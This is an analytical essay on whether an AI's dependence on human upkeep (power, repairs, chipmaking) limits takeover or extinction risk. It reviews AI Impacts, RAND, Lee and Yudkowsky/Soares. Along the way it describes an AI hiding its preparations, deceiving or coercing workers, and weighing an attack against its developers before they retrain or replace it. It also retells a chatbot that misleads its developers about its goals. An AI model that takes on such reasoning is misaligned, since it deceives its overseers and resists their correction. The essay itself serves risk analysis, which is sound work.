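# Is the difficulty of keeping an AI running a real barrier to AI catastrophe?

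## What it takes to keep an AI running, and where that enters the argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT run on specialised chips in data centres, large buildings full of computers. People run the power plants that supply these buildings, repair the machines, pay the bills and fix the software. Some researchers fear that a future AI system could seize control of human affairs or kill everyone. It would still need electricity and working chips afterwards, but the people who provide them today might be dead or unwilling to help. Is that need a serious obstacle to an AI catastrophe, or could any system capable of defeating humanity also keep itself running, or get people to do it?

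"Upkeep" is all the work that keeps an AI system running: administering software, paying for computing, making repairs, supplying power and replacing hardware. An AI system has "operational competence" if it can do upkeep reliably over a long time, including when something unexpected breaks.

### Six layers of upkeep

An AI system could run much longer without some layers of upkeep than without others. The intervals below are rough orders of magnitude for the case where people stop the work in one layer but continue it in the rest.

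| Layer | Who does the work today | How soon neglect would stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Software faults | Engineers at the AI company and its cloud provider | Minutes to days |
| Bills | Finance staff, spending the money of customers and investors | Whenever the supplier cuts off service |
| Power | Grid operators, power-plant crews and fuel suppliers | Hours to weeks |
| Broken servers and cooling | Data-centre technicians and parts suppliers | Days to months |
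| Worn-out chips | Technicians who install replacements | Years |
| The industry that makes chips and power equipment | Miners, factory engineers, toolmakers and transport workers in many countries | Up to decades, depending on stocks of spares |

Maintaining software and paying bills require no physical work. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools or machines, can in principle restart a crashed program or pay an invoice from anywhere. It may have to act fast, since a bad update can halt a service within minutes. It would also need a source of money. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists stealing, investing and selling products or services among the ways an AI system could get it.

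When the public grid fails, batteries and generators supply power for a while. Practical Engineering (2022) gives four to eight hours for the backup batteries at most telecommunications sites and notes that data centres often have a generator as well. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright put the combined output of the diesel generators at such sites at 35 gigawatts, Fortune (2026) reported after a winter storm. But someone has to deliver the fuel they burn. Some power plants need less attention than others. The Straight Dope, a popular question-and-answer column, estimates that most hydroelectric plants in good condition would run for days or weeks unattended. Some AI companies hope to leave the grid and generate their own electricity. According to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), investors know too little about how reliable such sites are. Leaving the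 grid would also only move the work of keeping the power on from a utility's staff to the company's own.

AI data centres need frequent, routine repairs. Their electricity demand swings sharply, and some operators install batteries to smooth it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the strain has sometimes forced operators to replace those batteries within months or even weeks. Cracked or worn devices can also cause an arc flash, a jump of current between conductors that may damage the AI chips. A technician with spare parts can fix these faults, but if nobody does, they accumulate until too few machines work to keep the AI running.

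The chips themselves last longer. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual AI chip, lasts about five to seven years. Making new ones takes a worldwide industry with only a few key companies at each step. Much of what its engineers know is tacit knowledge, learned through practice and never written down. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Power equipment is also slow to build. According to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*, a new data centre can be running in a year, but the energy infrastructure to supply it could take a decade.

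Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (an organisation that measures what AI systems can do), guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. She offers no count, and she would like someone to map the whole production chain to get one. That would be difficult. Clara Collier, who interviewed her, points out that the chips and energy that directly support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy, because someone also has to mine the ores and organise the transport.

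At the opposite extreme, AI would need no people at all. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, industry, power supply and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. With hardware like today's, robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years.

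Her definition requires more than survival. Machines that lasted twenty years on stored spares and then stopped would not meet it. It also depends on what AI has been deployed to do, not only on what it can do. An AI system might be able to run a power plant through robots while people still did the work there. If those people all died, the system might struggle to build and deploy the robots in time.

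### Which outcomes need long upkeep

An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. Human control is people's ability to notice what an AI does, correct it and shut it down. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition in an international report on AI safety, where the AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their definition because it limits the term to catastrophic cases.

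Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting power over human affairs against people's will, whether or not people survive. Extinction is narrower and means that every human dies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction. They also describe a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes.

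The need for upkeep looks greatest in the case of extinction. Cotra argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would destroy themselves too. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, describes his team's study of how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone. The team judged that nuclear war would leave survivors. A combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect or kill them by other means. Vermeer therefore lists the ability to carry on without human support among four things an AI would need, along with the objective of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, and the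 ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing.

Vermeer's requirement is weaker than self-sufficiency, because the AI would have to last only until the final survivors were dead or certain to die, which might take months or years. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not care about its own survival, and compares this to human murder-suicide. An AI might also complete most of the steps needed to cause extinction before society collapsed. In Vermeer's climate scenario, the lethal step is producing a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases, which persist in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Human workers could keep the factories and the AI running during production, if the AI evaded international monitoring.

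An AI that takes over needs upkeep for as long as it holds power, but living people can provide it. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could keep robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. The systems would also have time to reduce that dependence. Existential Risk Observatory, a group that published a reply to Vermeer, argues that an AI would not need to hurry once people have lost control, because the loss would probably last.

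Other harms need much less. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control if AI causes enough disruption, even if no AI gains control. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a single brief action could have lasting consequences. They also describe a slow route to permanent disempowerment, in which people and institutions hand over one decision after another until they have no realistic way to take them back. The AI would run for a long time in that case, but its upkeep would pose no special problem, since the institutions that relied on it would have strong reason to keep paying for it.

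### A formula for the dispute

Arguments about AI catastrophe do not always treat upkeep as a separate step. A Lawfare review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Upkeep is part of the second question. Carlsmith's report also has no separate premise for upkeep, which falls under the premise that AI systems' pursuit of power would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.

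A formula can separate upkeep from the rest:

P(catastrophe) = P(G) × P(K given G) × P(F given G, K) × P(U given G, K, F)

P stands for probability, and the letters stand for four events:

- G: an AI system has a harmful goal.
- K: the system has the capability to overcome human resistance.
- F: human control fails.
- U: the system stays running long enough to cause the catastrophe, whether it does the upkeep itself or people do it.

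K does not have to mean superhuman intelligence. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog Cold Takes that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated.

As an invented example, suppose the probability of a harmful goal is 0.2, and K and F each have a probability of 0.5, given what comes before them. The probability of all three is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 1 in 20. If the probability of U given those three is 0.1, the risk of catastrophe is 0.005, or 1 in 200, so the need for upkeep removes nine-tenths of the risk. If it is 0.95, the risk is 0.0475, and the need for upkeep removes only one-twentieth. Upkeep is therefore a real obstacle only if the probability of U, given the other three events, is well below 1.

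The formula follows from the multiplication rule of probability. Sienicki and Sienicki use the same rule for their own product of probabilities and note that the events need not be independent. This matters because K and U are surely related, because skill at planning, engineering and persuasion would help an AI both overcome resistance and maintain itself. K and U are still different, and Yamakawa (2024) holds that a system's ability to sustain itself in the physical world differs fundamentally from intellectual ability. An AI might win a conflict through hacking and deception and then be unable to replace a burnt-out generator.

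Carlsmith used this kind of calculation in 2021. He assigned probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to six premises, each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them. This gave a probability of about 5% that by 2070 power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The method is very sensitive to its inputs. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

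He also listed some ways a chain of premises can mislead, and they apply to U. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true, so they may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Anyone who estimates U by looking at today's chatbots makes this mistake, because U applies to a system that has already overcome human resistance. Extra premises also tend to lower the final figure, since people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Adding U to an estimate that already allowed for upkeep would count the same difficulty twice. For example, people's ability to shut an AI down by cutting its power belongs under F, and anyone who has lowered F for that reason should not lower U for it too.

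Finally, Carlsmith warns that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Even if AI has no harmful goal, human misuse of it could cause a catastrophe, and so could the gradual handover of decisions that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. The formula leaves out these routes, so the total risk is higher than its result.

U depends on how long the AI needs upkeep, which might be only hours for a brief attack but would be indefinite for an AI that meant to outlive humanity. It also depends on the date. Carlsmith expects that an AI would find automated factories, vehicles and electrical grids much easier to control than ones that require human labour, and that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time very capable systems exist. If U were 0.1 while people did most of the physical work and 0.95 once robots did it, the illustrative risk would rise from 0.005 to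 0.0475 with no change in the other three factors.

Most people who disagree about upkeep hold one of three positions. AI Impacts considers upkeep a real barrier, because an AI that killed everyone would also destroy what sustains it. In their book, outlined in AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares see the danger as losing control of superhuman AI. On this view, a system able to defeat humanity could also keep itself running. Others expect people to do the upkeep, because an AI could pay, persuade, deceive or threaten them.

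## The case that upkeep is a real barrier

People who consider upkeep a real barrier can grant much of what worries everyone else. They can suppose that an AI is misaligned, that it plans better than any person and that it could defeat anyone who fought it. Their argument is about what would happen to its machines afterwards. In a strong form, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems run only while people supply power, make repairs and replace worn-out hardware.
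2. An attack that killed most people, or turned them against the AI, would stop that work.
3. The AI would need to keep running after the attack, either to deal with survivors or to pursue goals that lie years ahead.
4. To keep running, it would have to do the work itself, and it could not be sure of succeeding without long practice on real equipment.
5. Such practice would take years and would be hard to hide, so people would have time to intervene.

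Conclusion: an AI that still depended on people would probably either hold back from such an attack or fail to finish it.

In the formula above, U fails if an AI attacks and then breaks down. If the AI held back from attacking, or if people caught it practising, human control would not have failed, so the difficulty of upkeep would lower F instead.

### Killing everyone as a form of suicide

AI Impacts developed much of this argument in reply to Yudkowsky. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The AI Impacts post answers that both sides of a conflict can lose. An AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself, because the dead would include the people who run the power plants and make their spare parts. Chips would be especially hard to replace, since making them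 depends on tacit knowledge that other organisations have struggled to copy from the leading firms. An AI that had read every textbook on chipmaking might still lack that knowledge.

That is true of an AI that attacks without preparing. Yudkowsky was describing how complete the defeat would be, and an AI might spend years preparing first. Three of the four objections the post considers describe ways to prepare.

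One objection is that the AI could work out how to do everything itself. AI Impacts agrees that it might, but thinks it would have to test its skills before it could trust them. Otherwise it would be risking its whole future on abilities it had never used. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce that risk but not remove it, since most people have fully capable hands and still have to learn each trade.

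Whether an AI would attack before it could reliably keep itself running depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. Suppose it would have a 30% chance of keeping itself running after an attack now, and a 90% chance if it first practiced for ten years. Suppose also that the attack would succeed either way and that the AI cares only about keeping itself running afterward. Waiting is better only if the AI has more than a one in three chance (0.3 ÷ 0.9) of getting through those ten years without people discovering, retraining or replacing it. A patient AI that felt safe would wait, but one that expected its developers to replace it within a year might attack now, even though it would probably destroy itself.

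Another objection is that the AI could test the relevant skills first. The post replies that people would detect this much more easily than deception about the AI's goals, because chip factories and electric grids are hard to hide. It mentions one exception, which is that people might ask for the test. Its example is a request to design von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves, and it calls such a request obviously dangerous. But more ordinary requests would also provide practice. A utility that hired an AI to run its grid, or a chip maker that hired one to tune its machines, would be giving it practice in the skills it supposedly lacks. People would see this practice but have no reason to object to it.

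The AI might also enslave the people who have the skills, or persuade them to help, until it had learned the skills itself. AI Impacts thinks it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people. They live all over the world and may disagree about politics, so winning them over would be much harder than persuading a small group the AI had selected. This is a good objection if the plan depends on telling the workers what they are working for, but it is weaker if they believe they still work for an ordinary company.

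The remaining objection is that the AI might not care whether it survived. The post assumes an AI with long-term goals, which it must survive to pursue. Without such goals, the suicide argument fails, but there is also much less reason to expect the AI to kill everyone. That expectation rests largely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would all find it useful to gather resources and protect themselves. An AI that had no goals beyond next week would have less use for the world's resources.

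The reply does not cover every case. A short-term goal could still require mass killing, for example if a military AI had orders to win a war within days. An AI could also want extinction for its own sake, and would then lose nothing by dying after everyone else. AI Impacts concedes that such murder-suicide deserves attention, even if it seems a smaller problem than killing for power. It therefore concludes only that an AI that killed everyone before securing its supply chain would risk its own destruction, so killing everyone that early cannot be the usual route to lasting power.

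One critical commenter on the AI Impacts post accepts that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and thinks the interesting question is how many more. The commenter thinks the post overstates the difficulties because it never looks at them from the perspective of an AI that wanted to solve them. The commenter starts by asking how a person with the influence that AIs might gain in the next decade or two, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, could help an AI run without people. The officer could order several years' worth of spare parts, invest in maintenance robots or choose a site next to a hydroelectric dam, and each decision would have an ordinary business justification. The commenter does not estimate how much longer an AI could run with these measures, but the examples weaken the claim that preparation must be conspicuous.

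### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published the RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction. Vermeer gives the main figures in Scientific American, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusions.

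| Threat | Main figures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Nine countries hold just over 12,000 warheads. Exploding all of them would raise less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and could not irradiate all usable farmland. | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. | Likelihood undetermined, but extinction not ruled out |
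| Potent greenhouse gases | A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, would leave nowhere habitable. | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

Vermeer's article calls pathogens a plausible extinction threat, which is a firmer claim than the study makes about them. The greenhouse gases came closest to refuting the hypothesis.

The study lists the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers" among the four capabilities an AI would need. The pathogen scenario shows why most clearly. An AI might release a virus from drones over populated areas. As the pandemic spread, the people who maintained the AI would die or stop coming to work, and the infrastructure the AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down. The AI could then do nothing about communities that had isolated themselves.

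AI Impacts assumes that the AI wants to survive, whereas RAND assumes that it wants human extinction and finds that it might break down before achieving this. The AI Impacts argument therefore would not apply to an AI that did not care about its own survival, but such an AI would still have to satisfy RAND's condition.

The need to operate without maintainers is weaker for the other threats. According to The Sociable, the study lists three minimum capabilities for the greenhouse-gas scenario: organising large-scale chemical manufacturing, hiding what it was doing, and having extinction as an objective. Operating without maintainers is not among them, although the article's general list includes it as a fourth capability for every scenario. The shorter list makes sense because the gases would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped. The amount of upkeep an AI needs therefore depends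 on how much follow-up work its method requires.

Combining methods could also reduce that work. According to the study, a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if someone also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. Extinction could therefore follow even if enough people survived at first to rebuild, and no AI would have to be running by then.

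RAND does not claim that the obstacle will last. In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to. He opposes shutting down AI development and recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the dangerous gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research.

### Intelligence without hands or factories

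Timothy B. Lee came to a similar view by asking what an AI could physically do. His earlier essay *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*, on his site Understanding AI, argues that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. When he wrote it, few if any robots had the dexterity to fix overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. One reply below the essay compares the AI to European colonists in North America, who had guns because they brought them from Europe. If they had arrived without tools, they would have needed decades to make guns, however clever they were.

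Lee applied this argument to Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs earn money and use it to build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He gave his imaginary AI a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers, and asked what it would do next. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would figure out what they were building, and some would report it. On a remote Pacific island, the AI would have to build ports and airports before building factories, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make small arms, but a global war would also require heavy equipment. Lee admitted that a superintelligent AI might think of something he cannot.

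Most of this concerns the AI's ability to win a war, which belongs under K in the formula. It bears on upkeep because winning a war and keeping an AI running require many of the same things. An AI that could not set up a weapons factory unnoticed would also struggle to set up a factory for transformers or chips.

Readers of Understanding AI objected that an AI would not need robots to act in the physical world. One pointed out that he could earn money from a remote job and use it to hire people in cities he would never visit. Another imagined a rogue AI inside an Amazon warehouse system, shipping goods anywhere while the staff packed them as usual. Lee called the warehouse example interesting, but had trouble seeing how an AI could get from traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones to taking over the world. The examples show that an AI could direct some physical work without the workers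 suspecting anything, but not that it could keep a power station running once those workers had gone.

Lee also concedes it is entirely plausible that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He would rather keep AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure than try to prevent hostile AI from existing. The barrier therefore depends on a policy that governments and companies would have to keep up. One reader replied that keeping AI and robots out of physical work would mean giving up large gains in productivity. Cotra and Lee record that by the time of their debate, Lee had come to think self-sufficient AI might never happen.

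### Why reliable work might come slowly

The best support for the premise that AI would need long practice comes from research on how new technology enters workplaces. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton University researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. The essay discusses work in which mistakes are expensive and simulation is difficult, and operating grids and factories is work of this kind, although the essay is not about upkeep.

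"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes progress in AI methods from building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Methods can improve quickly while products and adoption lag. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers could not safely put large numbers of unproven cars on the road. The essay calls this recurring problem the capability-reliability gap.

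A system can pass its tests and still fail in use. The software company Epic sold a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. An AI that had learned to run a power plant only from past records could make the same kind of error, because those records include the human operators' corrections.

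Tacit knowledge adds further delay. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that because of it, AI will have to learn separately in each sector, and perhaps in each organisation for complex tasks. Electrification shows how long it can take to reorganise work around a new technology. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came once factory owners had rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

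More recently, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Their measures included outcome consistency, the degree to which an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. An agent that succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)², so it scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Outcome consistency was low across all the models. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness to disturbances and the accuracy of an agent's confidence in its own work, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks.

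Unreliability is a bigger problem for an agent that works alone. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, yet be unacceptable on its own. An AI handling its own upkeep would have no person to check its work, and it would have many tasks to complete. If it had to make 1,000 critical repairs, each with an independent 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it could notice and fix 99% of failed repairs, that chance would rise to about 99%.

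The ability to recover from faults therefore matters a great deal, and on this point the study gives the barrier position less support. When the researchers made software tools fail at random, most models kept nearly all of their usual accuracy. Rewording their instructions disrupted them more. A failed software call is much easier to work around than a burnt-out transformer, and two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of work. Still, the models did relatively well on the test that most resembles coping with breakdowns.

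An AI maintaining itself could also accept lower reliability than any regulator would. US aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, because passengers would die. A rogue AI could tolerate fires, blackouts and dead bystanders as long as enough of its chips kept working. Some of the slowness that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from regulation, retraining and cautious buyers. An AI that had seized a power plant would face none of these, though it would still have to learn how that plant behaved.

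In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument about slow diffusion applies to the labour market. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They had human attackers in mind, but a hostile AI would have the same advantage during an attack. It would lose much of that advantage afterwards, when it had to keep an industry going.

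The newsletter also examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Its two authors and three colleagues objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that Google had not clearly defined what counted as human intervention, and that it had released neither the code nor the logs. They still saw the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods, with little or no human help, without getting stuck or confused. Google's set-up could shut down and restart agents that got stuck. This is easy in software but often impossible with physical equipment, so the project is better evidence that agents can handle the software layer of upkeep unattended for long periods than that they can handle the other layers.

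How much the Knight First Amendment Institute essay reassures readers also depends on how capable they expect AI to become. The essay gives a median forecast without probabilities, leaves out military AI, and rejects the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. Readers who think an AI could far exceed human abilities will doubt that it would need decades to learn to run a power plant.

### Impossible, later, or only harder for extinction

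These arguments can support three different claims: that the need for upkeep makes an AI catastrophe impossible, that it delays one, or that it makes only extinction harder to cause.

To show that upkeep makes catastrophe impossible, someone would have to establish that AI will never be able to do its own upkeep, that people will never do it for a hostile AI, and that no AI could finish a catastrophe before its machines stopped. No one discussed here defends all three claims. AI Impacts allows that an AI could learn the skills, and RAND found that a long-lasting gas could in principle make the planet uninhabitable. Lee comes closest because he thinks self-sufficient AI might never happen, but an AI could rule over living workers without being self-sufficient.

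The claim about delay has better support. Chip making and power engineering depend on knowledge that people acquired slowly, and the history of electricity and self-driving cars suggests that AI will not master such work as quickly as it mastered chess. On this view, U is low today and rises as robots improve and companies give AI more physical work. It is uncertain how long the delay will last, and it could end sooner than expected if businesses automate the work for their own reasons. Evidence that machines had run a power plant for a year without human help would sharply weaken the case.

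The case that upkeep is a barrier is strongest for extinction, because killing everyone also kills the workers who keep the AI running. AI Impacts and RAND both built their arguments around that outcome, and RAND deliberately excluded lesser catastrophes. Someone could accept RAND's whole analysis and still expect an AI to govern billions of people, including those who run its power stations.

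## The case that goals, capabilities and control are the hard part

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect an AI that could defeat humanity to have little trouble keeping itself running. They think the outcome depends almost entirely on what goals AI systems have, how capable they become and whether people can control them. One argument for this view is that an AI able to outplan and overcome humanity could also learn to run a power plant. Another is that companies will get good at keeping AI running because they notice outages and can try again after each one, whereas a wrong goal may stay hidden until nobody can correct it.

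People are safer if an AI would find it hard to keep itself running, but they are in more danger if alignment is hard, because they have to solve that problem themselves. Someone could therefore dismiss upkeep as a barrier and still think the risk is small, because they expect people to solve alignment.

Yudkowsky set out many of these ideas in *AGI Ruin*, the 2022 post that AI Impacts answered. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He and Soares developed the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and answer objections on its website. The book is about superintelligence, an AI that would surpass every person at almost every mental task. Kraus notes in his 2025 Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, that the two are not worried about any AI that exists today.

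### From defeating humanity to running a power plant

The capability argument starts from the fact that one general ability can serve many fields. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter post that summarises the case, points out that human brains can do astrophysics even though evolution never selected for it. It would be strange for an AI with this kind of general intelligence to be brilliant at strategy but helpless at electrical engineering.

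The book makes a similar point with a parable, which Scott Alexander quotes in his Astral Codex Ten review. Gods compete by sponsoring different species, and the god of the early humans predicts that their brains will take them to the Moon. The redwood-god objects that it cannot see how their metabolism will produce rocket fuel. The redwood-god is wrong because people learned to make things their bodies could not. On this view, anyone who objects that an AI has no hands makes the same mistake.

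But the early humans in the parable already had hands, and they needed two million years to reach the Moon. An AI would think much faster and could start from existing science, but it would begin with only the machines that people had connected to it or that it could hack.

*AGI Ruin* deals with upkeep more directly than the parable does. Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonable channel to the outside world could easily gain overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". In his example, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. The machines spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at a set time.

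The line about everyone on Earth falling over dead comes straight after this example. An AI with such machines would already have an industry that needed no human workers, so killing everyone would not necessarily shut it down. Yudkowsky does not describe the machines making chips or powering a data centre, but a technology that flexible could plausibly do both.

Much therefore depends on whether an AI could develop the technology quickly and with few experiments. Yudkowsky relies on analyses of what is physically possible, which cannot show how much trial and error the work would take. According to Kraus, the book argues that a superintelligence would run advanced simulations, extract everything it could from existing data and include safety margins for what it did not know. It would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could greatly speed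 up research, but thinks microscopic factories might still be very difficult to develop, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe more ordinary routes in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They write that an AI could take over robots by hacking them or deceiving their operators, and that companies might put AI in charge of whole fleets. The longer superintelligence takes to arrive, the more robots there will be. Alexander likewise expects investors to compete to build automated factories.

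The book's fictional AI, Sable, depends on people at first. According to The Spectator, it founds cults, pays organised criminals and sets up a robotics and bioweapons laboratory in a remote barn, using money from someone it has manipulated through gambling wins. It builds its microscopic factories later, so even in a story about superintelligence, the AI uses human labour before it becomes independent.

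Critics of the capability argument reply that skill at planning would not give an AI the physical means to carry out its plans. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* concludes that even with perfectly realistic simulations and the best possible learning method, a superintelligence could not get today's robots to do everything people can. An average man can lift at least 20 kg in each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kg and the Shadow hand, advertised as the most advanced five-fingered robotic hand in the world, can carry only 4 kg. Human hands are also extremely sensitive. A superintelligence might design a better robotic hand, but somebody would have to manufacture it in large numbers and install it wherever there was work to do.

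For some time, an AI might plan better than any engineer but still need people to do the physical work. *The industrial explosion* predicts that AI will direct human manual workers before fully autonomous robot factories exist, because directing people requires only better cognitive abilities.

This gap does not refute the capability argument, because a good planner would know about it and could wait until enough robots were in place, unless it expected its developers to replace it first. An intelligent AI is therefore unlikely to destroy itself by accident, but the robots may not be ready when it has to decide.

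Tacit knowledge is a different kind of obstacle, because an AI might learn it faster than people do. Yudkowsky points out that the game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed human knowledge of the board game Go in about a day, without studying any human games. He expects a smarter system to need less evidence than a person to reach the same conclusion, although there is a mathematical limit. One bit of information, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability.

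Suppose a turbine has broken down and there are 1,000 equally likely causes. Nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 possibilities, and ten can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so even a perfect reasoner might need ten. Ten is very few, which suggests that a superintelligence could do without much of an apprentice's long experience. But it would have to get the answers from that particular turbine. If one of them required opening the casing or reading a sensor that nobody had installed, more intelligence would not help. Go is easier in this respect because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine who won.

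The capability argument also depends on how the AI would defeat humanity. An AI that won through broad superiority in science and engineering could probably manage a power plant, but a narrower AI that won with an engineered pathogen might need little skill beyond biology and deception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the AIs able to defeat humanity are broad and 95% of those could keep themselves running, while only 20% of the narrow ones could. The share that could keep themselves running is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 72.5%, so the difficulty of upkeep would stop about a quarter of the AIs that could otherwise win.

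Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by limiting their claim to superintelligence, which is broad by definition. Their argument therefore gives little reason to think that a weaker AI, which might arrive years earlier, could survive alone. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, from If Anyone Builds It, they say they are predicting endpoints, not pathways. Truly dangerous AI might be six months away, or progress might stall for six years until someone has a critical insight that takes another six years to mature. The capability argument makes it likely that upkeep will eventually stop being a barrier, but it does not show when.

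### Why companies would notice an outage before a wrong goal

According to the feedback argument, people are likely to solve upkeep problems first because they get quick feedback on them. When a data centre loses power, customers complain and the owner loses money. Engineers can look for the cause, try a repair, see at once whether it worked, and try something else if it didn't. Companies would pay for better upkeep even if nobody had heard of AI takeover, and any AI that did the work for them would learn from the same failures.

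A wrong goal might produce no such signal. The book's example, as Alexander retells it, is Mink, a chatbot its developers train to keep users engaged. Mink ends up preferring artificial conversation partners to people. While it still depends on its developers, it keeps them happy by saying it wants good chats with humans. The company has a popular product and sees no reason to change it. Once Mink becomes superintelligent, it kills everyone and talks to AIs it has made for the purpose.

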